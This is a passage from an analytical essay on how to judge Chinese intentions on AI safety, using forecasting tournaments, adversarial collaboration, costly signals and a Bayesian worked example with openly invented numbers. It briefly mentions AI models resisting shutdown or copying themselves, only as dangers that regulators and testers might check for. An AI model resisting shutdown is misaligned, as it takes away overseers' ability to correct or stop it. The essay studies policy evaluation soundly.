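These tournaments can't settle whether Beijing is serious about AI safety, because no event will ever decide it. Organisers would have to break the question into smaller ones, such as these:

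- Will China have a mandatory standard by the end of 2027 that requires developers to test whether their models resist shutdown?
- Will either government announce by the end of June 2027 that it has used the incident channel agreed in September?
- Will a Chinese regulator say publicly by the end of 2028 that it refused to approve a model for a reason other than its content?

Analysts who agree with Sheehan and those who agree with Colville should answer the question about the shutdown standard differently, so the result would show which group understood Chinese regulators better, but it would reveal much less about a treaty. The choice of questions can also mislead, as a translator's choice of documents can. A tournament with ten questions about regulation and none about the army would reward people who know the regulators.

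Skill at forecasting politics may not extend to AI. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest that included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They gave only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved, and the experts in the contest also greatly underestimated progress. Chinese leaders' choices will depend partly on how fast AI improves, so a tournament on Chinese policy needs people who follow the technology as well as people who read Chinese.

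### Rival teams

Analysts can also organise their disagreements. A *devil's advocate* attacks the group's preferred answer. In *dialectical inquiry*, two groups build opposing answers from opposing assumptions and then debate them. In a study of middle managers working on strategic planning, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) found that groups using either method made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, summarise earlier studies that found the same advantage over methods without conflict.

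*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy on teams whose members each held information that the others lacked. Teams that used it made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Knowledge is similarly divided among people who study Chinese AI policy, since one may know the regulators, another the laboratories and a third the language of Party documents.

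These experiments took place in laboratories, where researchers could judge the quality of a decision soon afterwards. Governments have found the methods harder to use. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how, after the surprise attack on Israel, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal system for challenging estimates, but the initiative failed to produce a decision. The members of Team B, which followed in 1976, already shared a dark view of Soviet aims. No other team argued that the CIA was too alarmed, so the exercise could only push the estimates toward greater alarm.

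A fairer contest on China would have one team argue that Beijing is more willing to restrain AI than Washington thinks, and another that it is less willing. Both teams would work from the same documents, and they would not have to agree at the end. The US National Academies cite research in private companies which found that people are most satisfied when the final product presents the majority's view and includes dissents as qualifications. American intelligence estimates recorded dissents in footnotes, but the Air Force dissented on Soviet aims for so long that readers could easily have learned to skip its footnotes.

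*Adversarial collaboration* is more demanding. Opponents jointly design tests that would decide between their views, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) used it to examine the danger of AI in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people worried that AI might destroy humanity or cause an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

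The two groups barely changed their estimates. The median fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers had started paying attention to AI, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

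The groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A collaboration on Chinese intentions might do better, because the disputed events would come sooner than 2100. But participants who disagree about how governments generally behave may still learn little from one new regulation. The exercise would be worth holding even if nobody changed their mind, because each side would have to write down in advance what evidence would count against its view. Someone who shares Colville's view, for example, would have to say whether they would change their mind if a regulator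 rejected a politically obedient model because it failed a shutdown test.

### Signals and indices

All these methods work better with better evidence. In a 1970 book on how states manage their images, Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence. *Signals* are words or acts whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a diplomatic note or a speech. A dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. *Indices* are evidence that observers believe is tied to what a state can do or wants to do, and therefore hard for the state to manipulate.

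Khrushchev's claim to be mass-producing missiles was a signal, and the number of test flights that American radar picked up was an index. Gorbachev's 1988 promise to the United Nations was a signal until Soviet tank divisions left Eastern Europe.

An index can become unreliable when the other side learns that observers are watching it. Henry Wallace believed that what he saw in Kolyma was not staged, but his hosts had taken down the watchtowers. Observers can also misread a genuine index. The Soviet General Staff saw that American missile silos were poorly protected and wrongly concluded that the Americans planned to fire first.

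A *costly signal* is an act that a government would be unlikely to take if it did not mean what it said. It may pay the cost at once, for example by giving up a profitable product, or only if it breaks its word, for example by letting in inspectors who could expose it. The following acts would count in Chinese AI policy:

- A company or regulator holds back a flagship model because of a safety test while competitors release theirs.
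- Regulators refuse to approve a model from a favoured company because it resists shutdown.
- The government postpones its 2027 target for the spread of AI agents, because tests found the agents unsafe.
- A state institute publishes bad results for the country's leading models on a danger such as biological weapons.
- Beijing uses the incident channel to report an accident in a Chinese laboratory that the Americans would not otherwise have discovered.
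- Beijing stops companies from releasing their most powerful models for free download, and so gives up some influence abroad.
- Beijing accepts foreign inspection of its largest data centres in return for inspection of American ones.

Only the offer of inspection bears directly on whether China would keep an agreement, while most of the other acts show what it would do on its own. An analyst also has to ask what the people who take an action give up by doing so, which may differ from what an American would give up. A company that is short of chips might lose little by delaying a model and calling the delay a safety measure. Officials might restrict downloads to keep foreign competitors from copying Chinese work.

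### An example with invented numbers

In this example, an analyst assesses the claim that Beijing would accept slower frontier development for the sake of safety. She starts at even odds, a probability of 50%. For each new piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. All the probabilities are invented.

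She first learns that a Chinese safety framework lists loss of control among the risks of AI. She thinks this would be 90% likely if the claim were true and 70% likely if it were false, because a government that would never slow down might still want to look responsible. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, so her odds rise from 1:1 to about 1.3:1 and her probability rises from 50% to 56%.

Now suppose she learns that a leading company held back its flagship model on safety grounds. She estimates that she had a 30% chance of finding such a case if the claim is true and a 3% chance if it is false. That ratio of 10 raises her odds to about 13 to 1, or a probability of 93%.

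If she makes a fair search and finds no such case, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.72, and her probability falls from 56% to 48%. The fall is small because she expected a 70% chance of finding nothing even if the claim was true. A fair search means reading company announcements and regulators' notices in Chinese and asking people in the industry. If she had looked only in English-language newspapers, finding nothing should lower her probability even less.

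Other analysts could reasonably dispute her numbers. One may think companies often cite safety to explain delays that have other causes, so such a case would turn up 15% of the time even if the claim were false. Another may think Chinese companies would keep such a decision secret, so an outsider would have only a 10% chance of finding one even if the claim were true. Others may start with different odds.

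| Assumptions | After the framework | Model held back | Fair search finds none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 56% | 93% | 48% |
| Companies often blame safety for other delays (0.3 against 0.15) | 56% | 72% | 51% |
| Companies usually keep it secret (0.1 against 0.03) | 56% | 81% | 54% |
| Original numbers, but starting at 20% | 24% | 76% | 19% |
| Original numbers, but starting at 80% | 84% | 98% | 79% |

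In every row, a held-back model changes the probability far more than the framework does. A held-back model would raise a starting estimate of 20% to 76%. A fruitless search would lower a starting estimate of 80% only to 79%, so two people who started at 20% and 80% could stay far apart for years even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

The method can also go badly wrong if the analyst counts the same evidence twice. Suppose she finds ten official documents that list loss of control and multiplies by 1.3 for each. Her probability would rise from 50% to about 93%, as high as if she had seen the framework and a held-back model. But if nine of the documents copied their wording from the first, those nine add almost no evidence. Before multiplying for each document, she has to ask how likely it was given the ones that already existed.

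### A checklist

1. Write the claim in full, with its conditions. People who shortened Amodei's forecast to "China won't slow down" lost the part about strong evidence of danger.
2. Check who issued the text, when, and what the Chinese says. Analysts in the 1980s quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s as current doctrine, and China Daily credited a committee's framework to the whole government.
3. Ask how likely the evidence would be if you were wrong. In 1958 the Air Force took a pause in Soviet missile tests as a sign of success, although it fitted failure equally well.
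4. Trace each report to its origin, and count the origins. Many Chinese articles on AI risk summarise the same American essays.
5. Before treating silence as evidence, ask whether you would have heard anything. Companies may test their models and not publish the results.
6. Give the most likely outcome and the worst plausible one separately. American forecasts of Soviet weapons added up the worst cases into a total that Moscow could not have paid for.
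7. Ask which part of the government could block the policy. Grechko signed the decision to protect Soviet missiles and then delayed it for years.
8. Write down what would change your mind, and set a date to check. American agencies were still reporting no basic change in Soviet doctrine six days before Gorbachev announced his cuts.
9. Give the draft to someone who disagrees, and judge his argument apart from his motives. The Army and Navy came closest on Soviet missiles, but their budget interests made them easy to ignore.

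### The objection about false precision

Critics object that figures such as 56% make guesses look like measurements. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability is often the wrong way to express it. If a die has a star on one face and possibly on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET calls the lower figure *belief* and the higher one *plausibility*, and would give decision-makers both.

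The objection is right that the second digit in 56% can't be defended. An analyst using the method should report something like "slightly better than even", with the range that other reasonable assumptions would produce. In the table, an analyst whose search found nothing could end up anywhere between 19% and 79%, depending mostly on her initial estimate.

Analysts who avoid numbers are still guessing, though. Someone who writes that a new framework "strongly suggests" that Beijing would slow down has also judged how likely the framework would be if Beijing would not slow down, but readers cannot see that judgment or dispute it. Two analysts can both write "possible" when one means 10% and the other 60%. Forecasters who state their numbers can later check whether the events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

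The range matters most when it includes the point at which a government would change its decision. Someone who would sign an agreement only if she were more than 75% confident that China would comply can't decide based on a range of 19% to 79%. If good inspections lowered the confidence she needs to 25%, most of the range would be above that threshold.
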